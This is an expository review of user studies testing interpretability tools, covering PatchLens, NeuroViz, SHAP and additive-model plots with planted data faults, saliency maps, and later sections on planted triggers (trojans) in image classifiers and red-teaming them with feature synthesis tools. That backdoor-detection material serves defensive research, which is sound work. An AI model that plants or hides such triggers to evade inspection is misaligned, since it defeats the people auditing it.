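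Ten more philosophy students then tried the first version of PatchLens. Nine completed the System Usability Scale (SUS), a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Their average score was 51.9, below the usual benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability. Lincroft and colleagues used the study to find faults, which is the right use for ten participants. They added a walkthrough because people couldn't navigate the tool alone. They also fixed a bug that had made two participants lose confidence in the tool by giving misleading results when a prompt ended in a space.

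### A knowledge test with 61 people

Unlike the CNN Explainer study, the main study had a comparison group and a test with right answers. Lincroft and colleagues recruited adults online who had no formal background in AI and randomly assigned them to one of two tools. After exclusions, 32 had used PatchLens with a guided tutorial and 29 had used Transformer Explainer, an interactive page that shows the parts of a small language model and how they fit together. Transformer Explainer was a demanding comparison because its developers had already found that its users answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who read blog posts or watched videos. Afterwards, everyone took the same 13-question multiple-choice test.

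| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Average usability (SUS) | 59.1 | Also below 68 |

The PatchLens group got 1.22 fewer questions right on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. The result is inconclusive because this range includes both no difference and a deficit of more than a fifth of the test. The study could reliably detect only differences of 2.20 questions or more. Detecting a difference of 1.22 equally reliably would have required about 200 participants.

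These results are not evidence that the tools teach equally well. To show that, researchers would have to choose in advance the largest difference they would count as negligible, say one question, and then find that the whole interval lies within that margin. Here the interval extends far beyond it on one side. The data rule out any sizeable advantage for PatchLens and lean towards Transformer Explainer. Lincroft and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways, and Transformer Explainer came out ahead each time, though by only 0.54 questions when they included six previously excluded participants.

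*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* shows how easily researchers can mistake "we found no difference" for "there is no difference".

That 2026 study tested ELIA, a tool that explains analyses of a language model's components, with 18 computer science undergraduates. They rated its pages for clarity, ease of use and plausibility, and answered comprehension questions, which is more than most such studies require. Students with more experience of language models tended to score higher, but the correlation of 0.30 was not statistically significant. The researchers took this "minimal performance gap" as a sign that the tool had lowered barriers for novices. But with only 18 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. Showing that ELIA narrowed the gap would also require a comparison with novices who didn't use it.

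### What the PatchLens test measures

Lincroft and colleagues interpret their inconclusive result as evidence about the test. One question asked what changes inside a model when the user adds examples to a prompt, and three of the four answers, including the right one, mentioned the model's "weights". Transformer Explainer uses that word, but the PatchLens tutorial explains the same idea without it, so a PatchLens user could understand the idea and still fail to recognise the right answer. This question accounts for only a quarter of the gap between the groups. Without it, the PatchLens group was still 0.91 questions behind out of 12.

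A larger limitation is that no question concerned a model's intermediate states. The questions covered, for example, whether a chatbot writes one token at a time, which earlier messages it takes as input and why it can state falsehoods confidently. Lincroft and colleagues restricted the test to material that people could learn from either tool, which is fair to both groups but leaves out what only PatchLens offers. They could have added a forward prediction task for the PatchLens group, showing participants two new prompts and asking which swaps would change the answer.

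The self-ratings would have been a poor substitute for the test because they would have ranked the two tools the wrong way round. PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group did but scored lower, although both differences could have been due to chance. Their ratings exceeded their accuracy on six of the nine topics, compared with one for Transformer Explainer. Lincroft and colleagues liken this to the overconfidence earlier researchers found among data scientists. Within each group, though, people who rated themselves higher tended to know more, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52.

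The clearest difference between the groups was that PatchLens users wrote 78 prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. This count comes from the software's logs, so it doesn't rely on participants' memory or self-knowledge, but it does reflect the design of the tools. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests writing one, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example. Many of the new prompts also followed the tutorial's patterns. For instance, 14 people made up their own arithmetic examples after a unit on them. This is evidence of active practice, which may help people learn, but the test results showed no sign that it had.

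PatchLens users also reported lower mental demand, a statistically significant difference. This could mean that the tool explains things better or that it requires less of its users. Participants' written comments partly fit the second explanation. About 45% of Transformer Explainer users mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge, against about 10% of PatchLens users, who more often had trouble operating the interface. PatchLens teaches hardly any technical terms, so its users had fewer to struggle with.

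### NeuroViz and evaluation by ratings

Few studies include a knowledge test. *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) presents a tool that animates the training of a small network, showing signals moving forward through the layers, errors moving back, and weights changing as the errors arrive. Thirty-one graduate students who had already studied neural networks tried it and six other tools, including CNN Explainer, in random order. They had five to seven minutes with each tool and no set tasks, then rated all seven for usability, workload and trust.

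NeuroViz had the highest average SUS score, 80.97, followed by TensorFlow Playground, an established teaching tool, at 77.82. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The evidence that NeuroViz outscored the other tools is stronger than Sharma and Rawassizadeh claim. They multiplied each p-value by six to allow for six comparisons, then divided the significance threshold by six, which makes the same correction twice. With a single correction, NeuroViz also scores significantly higher than CNN Explainer on usability, a result they describe as narrowly missing significance.

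CNN Explainer scored 65.48 here, below the benchmark of 68, although participants in its own study had given it averages above 6 out of 7 on nearly everything. The two studies used different questionnaires and tested different people. Wang and colleagues gave people who wanted to learn about CNNs a tutorial and most of an hour, while Sharma and Rawassizadeh gave people who already knew the basics a few minutes. Neither rating is wrong, because usability depends on who is using a tool and what they want to do with it.

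The trust ratings are harder to interpret. Participants rated how far they could rely on each tool and how confident they felt in the accuracy of its results, and NeuroViz again came first, with 4.20 out of 5. But when they ranked five of the tools for trustworthiness, it came third, behind TensorFlow Playground and CNN Explainer. The study didn't check whether the tools were accurate or whether participants could spot an error, so a tool with a convincing animation and a bug in its arithmetic might have scored just as well.

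People may also rate a display highly when it is unclear whether they got much from it. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 42 people designing a chatbot saw a visualisation of its likely personality, based on the model's internals. They rated the visualisation 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and were keen to use it again. But the researchers warned that participants may have struggled to tell how different instructions changed the chatbot's behaviour, which the visualisation was meant to make clear.

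Sharma and Rawassizadeh mostly word their conclusions to fit their evidence, writing of "perceived" interpretability and transparency. They plan a longer study of learning outcomes. Of the 26 participants who gave a clear answer, 19 said that the tools had changed how transparent they found neural networks, and several said networks were no longer "black boxes" to them. They may well have understood training better than before, but the study did not test their knowledge of it.

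## SHAP and additive-model plots: data scientists looking for planted data faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could spot errors. The NeuroViz study had not tested its students on this. The researchers put faults into a dataset, trained models on it, and observed whether people found the faults with two widely used plotting tools. They scored what people said against the planted faults.

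To choose realistic faults, the researchers interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company for about 40 minutes each and identified six common problems. They then recruited eleven others from a company mailing list to look for those problems.

### Two ways of plotting a prediction

The dataset was Adult Income, a public table based on the 1994 US census. Each row describes a person, with columns such as age, education and occupation, and the model predicts whether that person earned more than $50,000.

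Six of the eleven participants used plots of a generalised additive model (GAM). This kind of model has a separate curve for each column and adds up the values it reads off them:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_{\text{age}}(x_{\text{age}}) + f_{\text{edu}}(x_{\text{edu}}) + \dots$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of a high income. The plots show these curves, so they are an exact picture of the model.

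The other five used SHAP, a software package for explaining models that are too complicated to plot directly. Here the model was a set of boosted decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. SHAP splits the model's output for one person into a contribution from each column:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_{\text{age}} + \phi_{\text{edu}} + \dots$$

where $\phi_0$ is a baseline. To define $\phi_{\text{age}}$, imagine revealing the person's columns to the model one at a time and noting how much the output changes when age is revealed. The contribution is the average of that change over every possible order. A plot of $\phi_{\text{age}}$ against age for many people looks much like a GAM's age curve.

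Both tools also rank the columns by overall importance and break down the prediction for a single person. Neither model is a deep network, and the columns have names that anyone can understand. The study is therefore evidence about how people read plots and how to test them, but not about whether anyone can tell what happens inside a deep network.

### A spike at age 38

Datasets often have missing values, and a common fix is to fill each gap with the column's average. Kaur and colleagues imitated a case where this goes wrong by changing the ages of 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000 to 38, the average age across the dataset.

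As an invented example, suppose the table has 10,000 high earners, including 350 of the 1,000 people aged 38 (35%). The change sets the age of about 1,000 more high earners to 38. That age group now has about 2,000 people, of whom about 1,350 are high earners, so the share rises to about 67%. The share falls slightly at 37 and 39, because those ages lose a tenth of their high earners. A model trained on this table learns that being exactly 38 strongly predicts a high income, and its age curve has a spike there.

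People's incomes don't jump at 38 and fall back at 39, so the spike should make a data scientist suspect the data. If nobody catches the fault, the model will overestimate the incomes of people who really are 38. Its measured accuracy won't reveal the problem if the test data contain the same fault.

The plot accurately shows how the model treats age 38, so participants could read it correctly and still miss the fault. One saw that 38 had the highest positive influence and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate check and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" But that check used the same altered ages, so it was bound to give the same result. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) similarly reports that people were likely to misinterpret other explanations even though they were true and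 easy to understand.

### What the eleven found

Each participant had a printed tutorial and a programming notebook containing the data, a trained model and one of the tools. They explored freely, then answered ten questions, six of them about the common problems. The researchers credited them with finding a problem if they expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing when answering the relevant question.

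| Problem | What participants faced | Found by, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Ages changed to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Changes over time | A question about whether the 1994 model would work on current data | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as separate values | 1 |
| Redundant columns | Education included twice, under different names | 3 |
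| Arbitrary bins | Weekly hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 |
| Debugging difficulties | A request to improve the model using explanations of 20 errors | 8 |

The two high counts are weak evidence about the plots. Asking whether a model from 1994 would still work strongly suggests the answer, and participants got credit for the debugging question if they recognised that 20 cases were too few to draw a conclusion. The other four problems were in the data, and participants made only 11 of a possible 44 detections. They were still fairly confident, rating their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

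Even 11 out of 44 may be too high. "Not sure why" could count as confusion under the scoring rule, and the paper doesn't say whether it did. The scoring also has no penalty for false alarms, so a participant who was suspicious of everything would have been credited with finding all six problems. Researchers could correct for this by asking the same questions about columns they had not altered and comparing how often participants voiced suspicion.

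### What eleven people can show

Suppose a tool's developers claim that practitioners will notice a spike like the one at 38. If 90% of practitioners would notice it, the chance that four or fewer out of eleven do is about 1 in 44,000. If 80% would, the chance is still only about 1 in 500. Eleven people are therefore enough to refute the claim, at least for similar people in a similar setting.

Eleven participants are too few to estimate how often practitioners notice the spike. Four noticed it, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 11% to 69%, so nearly all practitioners might miss it, or only a minority.

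*Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021), a master's thesis done at the bank ING, is the closest thing to a replication, with ten data scientists taking part. Baghele used credit records instead of Adult Income because he feared participants would recognise that dataset. He planted a spike in the same way, in a column measuring the average age of an applicant's credit file. Nine of the ten noticed it, a much higher share than in the original study. If both groups had been equally likely to notice, a gap this large between them would arise only about 2% of the time, so the differences in setting probably mattered. Baghele's participants thought aloud instead of typing their answers, which may have given them more chances to voice a doubt.

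One participant noticed the spike and called it interesting, but still rated the explanation 7 out of 7 for reasonableness. On the subtler faults, the bank's data scientists did no better than Kaur and colleagues' participants. One of the ten found the duplicate categories, and two found the redundant columns.

### Scrambled plots as a placebo

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. They showed the participants static plots from one of the two tools, based on the same faulty data. For 97 participants, they rearranged the column names in the overall ranking and the single-person breakdowns so that the least important columns appeared most important and vice versa.

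The scrambled plots work like a placebo in a drug trial, because they look like the real plots but lack the information that is supposed to help. Unlike a sugar pill, though, a scrambled plot can mislead people. If people rate the real and scrambled plots equally, their ratings don't depend on what the plots show. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) calls this design a placebo-controlled study, and uses "placebo study" for a comparison between a sham and no treatment. The survey had no group without plots, so it can't show whether the real plots were better than no plots.

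The researchers found no difference between the real and scrambled versions in how reasonable people thought the explanations were, how ready they thought the model was for deployment, or how often they voiced suspicions. With groups of this size, the researchers would probably have detected a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations in either rating, so any effect on the ratings was probably modest.

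But participants who saw scrambled plots were clearly less confident that the underlying model was reasonable. They had probably noticed odd columns at the top of the ranking and blamed the model, when the fault was in the plot. Anyone who trusts the display would do the same. This is a serious problem for using people's reactions to test faithfulness, because a bad model and an inaccurate plot of a good model can produce the same reaction.

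Few participants could explain what they were looking at. The researchers asked them what the axes represented, and for the axis showing the scores they got these answers:

| Description of the score axis | Single-person breakdown | Curve for one column | Overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
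| Did not understand | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

This test is strict, because someone who writes only "SHAP value" may still know that a longer bar means a larger influence. But about half the answers showed no understanding, often confusing the scores with the model's predictions or the true incomes.

All the models had learned from faulty data, yet only 18.3% of participants rated them low on readiness to deploy, and another 14.2% were neutral. The remaining two thirds leaned towards deployment. Several justified this with a story that made the plots seem sensible, including one who had seen scrambled plots. Baghele's data scientists were much more cautious, with an average rating of 2.85 out of 7, but one reason they gave was that their model wasn't accurate enough.

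People who read the plots more accurately were less willing to deploy the model, as were people with more machine learning experience. More experienced people also had less confidence in the explanations and models, but these correlations were weak (−0.17 and −0.27), although Kaur and colleagues call them strong. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), which compares six kinds of explanation plot for biased models, also reports an inverse relationship between comprehension and trust.

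### Empty explanations

A placebo can also be a true but uninformative sentence. In the chess study by Shymanski and colleagues, some participants received empty explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", while others received useful ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The two groups were about equally satisfied. But when they solved puzzles without help, the group that had seen useful explanations averaged 0.129, against 0.102 for the other group, on a score that was higher for faster solutions with fewer moves.

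A third group, which got no explanations, was about as satisfied as the other two. The results therefore support the claim that satisfaction ratings can't be used to distinguish useful explanations from empty ones, but not Shymanski and colleagues' broader conclusion that most explanations raise satisfaction. They cite a small earlier study of a nutrition app by Eiband and colleagues that better supports a similar conclusion. In that study, empty explanations raised trust about as much as real ones.

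Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, applied the same idea to written summaries of SHAP values, using language models in place of human readers. The summaries raised the models' confidence but not the accuracy of their answers, and a placebo text also raised their confidence. Human readers may react differently.

### Stopping at a plausible answer

In *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), Kaur, Conrad and colleagues reported a later experiment that tried to explain why practitioners accept doubtful readings. They hypothesised that people satisfice, meaning they settle for an answer that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. They divided 119 practitioners into five groups and gave them the census data with the spike at 38 and the redundant education columns. One group worked in an ordinary notebook and had to make its own plots. The others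 had GAM plots, SHAP plots or one of two interactive dashboards.

Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and model. In one, a forward prediction task, they saw the breakdown for one person with the prediction cropped out. The correct answer was a high income, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. A tempting wrong answer was a low income, because the person had never married.

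The group without tools got 59% of the questions right and spent about 20 minutes. The groups with tools got 41 to 44% right and spent three to five minutes. The dashboards took more effort than the static plots but didn't improve accuracy. This is fairly good evidence that practitioners can do worse with ready-made plots than when they have to do the analysis themselves.

The evidence for satisficing is much weaker. The researchers pointed out that people with tools mostly chose answers classed as plausible. But each question had five options, of which three were classed as plausible and two counted as correct, so someone choosing at random would pick a plausible answer 60% of the time and be right 40% of the time. The groups with tools picked a plausible answer in 280 of 470 cases (also 60%), and their accuracy was barely above 40%. They may have satisficed, but many of them may have just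 clicked through the questions, since the researchers recruited online and paid everyone the same $25.

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) first recruited participants online for *From Curiosity to Caution*. Their call drew 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge, but interviews revealed that most of these participants knew less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers started again, recruiting through universities, professional groups and personal contacts, and observed 12 experts and 11 novices using SHAP on passenger records from the Titanic.

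This study used no planted faults, so it was not a replication. Novices relied heavily on SHAP, while experts skimmed its plots and often preferred their own code. The novices answered 81% of the follow-up questions correctly and the experts 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several experts noticed signs that the model had overfitted to unusual data points, but took them as a reason to distrust SHAP. Only two experts correctly traced the problem to the data and the model. Participants in the 2020 survey had apparently made the opposite mistake, blaming the model for a scrambled plot.

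## Saliency maps and synthesised images: predicting outputs and finding planted cues

A SHAP plot of census data labels each bar with a column name, but a saliency map for an image classifier only highlights pixels, so people have to decide for themselves which feature the bright pixels belong to. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked participants to name such features and to predict the classifier's output on new images. The maps had a large effect on which features participants named and a small effect on how well they predicted the output.

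### Predicting whether the network will find a cat

The classifier was VGG16, from the same family as the larger network in the NeuralVis study. Alqaraawi and colleagues adapted it to label photographs with any of 20 kinds of object. The network computes a score between 0 and 1 for each kind and reports the object if the score passes a threshold. The saliency maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the layers, dividing it up until every pixel has a share.

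The 64 participants, all with a technical background, saw 14 new photographs. For seven, they predicted whether the network would report a cat, and for the other seven, whether it would report a horse. Each photograph came with 12 similar examples to learn from. In six examples the network had found the animal, in three it had missed it, and in three it had reported an animal that wasn't there. One group saw a saliency map next to each example, another saw the network's scores, a third saw both, and the last saw neither. Nobody saw a map of the new photograph. Participants earned £8, plus 50p for each correct prediction.

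Participants who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). That is less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. Seeing the scores made no significant difference, and participants were about equally confident in all four groups.

Both percentages look worse when compared with always answering "yes", which would have scored 71% because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs (six times correctly and four times wrongly). The examples gave some evidence for this strategy, since the network had reported the animal in nine out of 12. Participants mostly assumed that the network would be right. They predicted a correct output 67% of the time, but the network was right on only 43% of the photographs because the researchers had deliberately included many errors.

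Each half of the sample made 448 predictions and, going by the reported percentages, the half with maps got 25 more right. Eighteen of those 25 were about the four photographs in which the network missed the animal, where accuracy rose from about 30% to 44%. On the six photographs that the network labelled correctly, accuracy was about 79% with or without maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support conclusions about particular kinds of outcome, and four photographs are so few that the overall effect might have disappeared with a different four.

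### Why naming features didn't help much with predicting

Before each prediction, participants listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to. The researchers sorted the answers into parts that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline, and general attributes, such as background, colour or image quality. With maps, 83.9% of the features participants named were such parts, compared with 54.6% without maps. Showing maps accounted for about 30% of the variation in what participants named, but only 6% of the variation in how well they predicted.

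Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that the maps helped participants learn which features the network is sensitive to. Their data support only the weaker claim that participants named the parts of the image that the maps highlighted. Nobody checked whether the network relied on those parts, for instance by painting out a horse's legs and running the network again.

Even correctly naming a feature isn't enough to predict the output. In one of the paper's examples, the network correctly detects a train and the map highlights the rails beneath it. In another, the network wrongly detects a train and the map highlights some lines that look like rails. A participant could reasonably conclude that the network uses rails. But if the next photograph shows a train in a station, with the platform hiding most of the track, the participant also has to know how much the visible rail adds to the score, how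 much the train itself adds and whether the total passes the threshold, none of which the maps show.

Maps can also highlight only things that have a location. If the network misses a horse because the photograph is too dark, there is no group of pixels to mark, and the maps for missed animals usually highlighted very little. Participants without maps mentioned background and colour more often than those with maps. The maps may therefore have distracted participants from attributes that mattered, but the study can't show this because nobody knew which attributes those were.

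The scores behind the 60.7% average show no sign of a split between a few people who understood the network and many who were guessing. Their standard deviation was about 11 percentage points, which is no more than luck would produce on 14 questions if everyone were equally good at the task. Baer and colleagues did find a split of this kind in their experiment with curves, where less correct heatmaps reduced the number of people who predicted accurately instead of making everyone slightly worse.

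*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people predicted a network's outputs. One used a network trained on a biased set of husky and wolf photographs, so that participants couldn't do well just by recognising the animals. In these experiments, people predicted the outputs less accurately with uninformative explanations than with no explanation.

### Dog classifiers for sale

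Researchers can score the features that people name if they have planted a cue. They plant one by altering the training images so that an irrelevant detail always accompanies one class, training the network, and checking that the detail changes its output.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a background cue. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs on images in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. Saliency maps for this network highlighted them.

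The researchers then asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience of machine learning. Participants saw photographs of dogs, along with the breed the network predicted and a saliency map made by one of three methods. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the network was ready for sale and gave a reason.

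One condition used a working network that classified ten dog breeds. Another used a network that had learned to associate each breed with a fixed background, such as sand dunes for Newfoundlands. The other three used a network trained on random labels, a network with its last layer reset to random weights, and the working network applied to breeds it had never seen.

Participants firmly rejected the networks in those last three conditions, mostly citing the wrong labels. A tester who sees a beagle labelled as a pug doesn't need a map to reject the network. The planted backgrounds are a better test of the maps, because the photographs in this condition had the same backgrounds as the training images and the labels therefore gave little sign of the problem.

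| Saliency method | Mean rating, sound network | Mean rating, network with planted backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Simonyan and colleagues proposed the first method, the pixel-by-pixel gradient. SmoothGrad averages that gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. With Integrated Gradients, participants rated the faulty network slightly higher than the sound one.

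Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models using the maps and rely mainly on the labels. This seems too pessimistic about the first two methods. Ratings fell by more than 1.5 points when the backgrounds were at fault, and most participants explained that the map hadn't highlighted the part of the image they expected. But the study had no condition without maps. The photographs showed each breed in its own scenery, which alone may have made some participants suspicious.

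### When nobody says what to look for

A real tester doesn't know which cue the network has picked up, or whether there is one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made this the main question. They planted three cues, one at a time: a small text tag like those on hospital X-rays, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. To confirm that a network used cue $c$ to recognise class $j$, they took images that had no cue and that the network did not assign to $j$, added the cue, and computed

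$$P(\text{prediction with } c \text{ is } j \mid \text{prediction without } c \text{ is not } j)$$

They counted a network as faulty if this probability was above 0.85 and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The researchers warned one group about possible irrelevant cues and gave the other no warning. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that someone has defined with example images, or a ranking of the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A control condition showed only the predictions. The median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), were:

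| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations gave the faulty network a median rating of 3, significantly lower than the ratings in the control condition. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless call all three methods ineffective, because participants didn't clearly reject the network. Since 3 is the midpoint of the scale, it is fairer to say that SmoothGrad and TCAV made people hesitate. The influential training images also made people hesitate about the network without the fault, so they wouldn't help a tester tell the two apart.

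Only people who had both a warning and TCAV leaned towards rejecting the faulty network. This fits how TCAV works, because it can confirm that a network responds to text tags only after someone has thought of text tags and collected images of them.

The ratings may not measure whether people found the cue. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that pilot participants judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. A participant may therefore have rated the faulty dog classifier 4 despite noticing the cue, or rated it 2 because they disliked something else. Asking each participant which feature they suspected, and scoring the answer, would have been more informative.

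Researchers still use ratings. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated 60 pairs of images and maps on whether the map provided enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification. Neither question has a known right answer. Baer and colleagues cite a comparison of three saliency methods by Kares and colleagues, in which the best method depended on whether it was judged by ratings, task performance or computed scores.

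### Cues that a map can't show

The 2022 paper also included a test without participants, which scored how similar the maps were to the planted cues, from close to 0 for unrelated images to 1 for identical ones. When a hand X-ray contained the tag and the network relied on it, the maps from four saliency methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. When the network ignored the tag, the maps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a tester who sees the tag highlighted can't be confident that the network uses it. When the cue was a blurred background, the maps for the faulty network scored only 0.13 to 0.21.

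A saliency map can't highlight a cue that isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that had learned to rely on a red patch in its training images. The classifier mistook an ordinary photograph of a sheep for a cow, and a Grad-CAM map of that photograph couldn't reveal the patch because the photograph didn't contain one. The researchers traced the error to the training images that had influenced it most and found the patch there. This result is more hopeful for methods based on training images than the 2022 ratings, but it comes from a computed analysis, not from people using the method.

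*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It compares the explanations of networks that have learned a cue with those of networks that haven't. If they differ, the explanations contain some information about the cue. But a tester usually has no second network for comparison, and so may still miss the cue.

### Two invented animals

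Sixt and colleagues asked 240 participants which attributes of an image were relevant to the network, rather than asking for deployment ratings. The researchers generated pictures of two abstract animals, each made of eight blocks, that differ in leg position. They also made colour and block shape partly predictive of the animal, and left attributes such as the background unrelated to it.

They tested whether the network had learned the cues they planted by changing one attribute at a time and recording how often the prediction flipped. Changing the legs flipped it in 41.7% of cases, colour in 7.1%, block shape in 3.9% and the irrelevant background in 2.6%. By this measure, shape is barely more important than the background. But changes in shape tended to push the network's score in a consistent direction, while changes in the background pushed it up or down at random. Researchers therefore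 have to decide what counts as using a feature before they can grade participants' answers, even with a synthetic dataset.

One group saw only a grid of 50 images sorted by the network's output. Another saw counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered step by step to change the prediction. The last group saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network's activations, illustrated with example images. People with the grid did better than those with the concepts and about as well as those with the counterfactuals, although those with the counterfactuals identified some attributes more accurately.

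People can therefore find some biases just by looking at enough inputs and outputs. A pilot for the same dataset, *Two4Two* (2021), measured how often this happens with subtle biases. Using only a simple display of examples, 43% of 30 participants identified a bias in colour and 47% a bias in rotation. Only 10% wrongly named one attribute that didn't matter, and 17% another. Unlike Kaur and colleagues' counts, these figures include a false-alarm rate.

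### Choosing a trigger from eight options

A tester who has no images containing the cue can try to generate some with a feature synthesis tool. These tools construct an image that pushes the network towards a chosen output, as feature visualisation does for a chosen unit. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested nine of these tools on a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object.

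The researchers planted 12 triggers, each of which made the network give a particular wrong answer. Four were small pictures pasted into a photograph, four were visual styles applied to the whole image, and four were everyday objects that happened to be in the scene. Each tool produced ten pictures for every trigger. The researchers divided 1,000 participants into ten groups of 100, one for each of the nine tools and one that saw the pictures from all of them. Participants chose which of eight possible triggers the pictures most resembled, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

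| What participants saw | How well they identified the triggers |
|---|---|
| Patches made by an image generator and optimised to fool the network (two versions) | Among the best, but below 50% on average |
| Real image patches to which the network responds much as it does to those synthetic ones | Among the best, but below 50% on average |
| Feature visualisations of the output unit for the wrong answer | Among the best with one way of constructing the image, no convincing success with another |
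| Feature visualisations of units inside the network | Worse than visualisations of the output unit |
| Triggers reconstructed by TABOR, a security tool | No convincing success |
| Pictures from all nine tools | Best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin |

The poor result for units inside the network matters because many visualisation tools are built around such units. Casper and colleagues picked the ten units that most raised the score for the wrong answer. They suggest that the network probably recognises a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that pictures of individual units contain a lot of irrelevant material.

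No tool helped people find the style triggers. Some apparent successes are doubtful too, because people who have to choose don't guess evenly among the options. If 100 people did guess evenly among eight options, 20 or more would be right only about 2% of the time, which would make a score of 25% convincing. But TABOR's pictures looked essentially like noise, and the researchers suspect that the noise sometimes happened to resemble the right option more than the others. They could have checked this by showing another group placebo pictures, generated from a network without the trigger.

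The list of options also gave participants a rough idea of what to look for, as the warning did in the 2022 dog study. In a later competition, entrants had no such list for four secret triggers, all everyday objects. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that five entrants made 15 correct guesses out of 20, and two entrants identified all four triggers. This is good evidence that the tools can reveal a trigger without a list of options. But the entrants were interpretability researchers who could use any method, so the result doesn't show that less expert users could do the same.

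The competition also improved on the previous best result of 49% for helping ordinary participants identify the original 12 triggers. Across the two rounds, at least one tool worked for every pasted picture and every everyday object, but the styles remained hard to identify. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) later described one of the entries, a tool developed mainly for pasted pictures, and confirmed that it performed poorly on the other kinds of trigger, especially styles.

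In a separate test without participants, Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods on the easier task of highlighting a trigger already pasted into the images. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector like the one that drew the coloured line in the digit example. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, beat it consistently. The maps in the 2020 dog study did better, perhaps because a whole background is a much bigger target than a small pasted picture.

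### From planted cues to natural ones

Casper and colleagues warn that planted triggers may be much easier to find than real faults, because planting tends to create an unusually strong association. The pasted pictures in their study produced the intended wrong answer 92 to 98% of the time. Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study required at least 85% for its planted cues. A cue that a network learns on its own may shift the output only slightly, and only in combination with other features.

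Strength can't be the whole explanation, though. The style triggers worked 82 to 100% of the time and nobody could find them, while the everyday objects worked only 31 to 43% of the time and people found them with some of the tools. Whether a tool can depict the cue and whether people have a word for it seem to matter at least as much.

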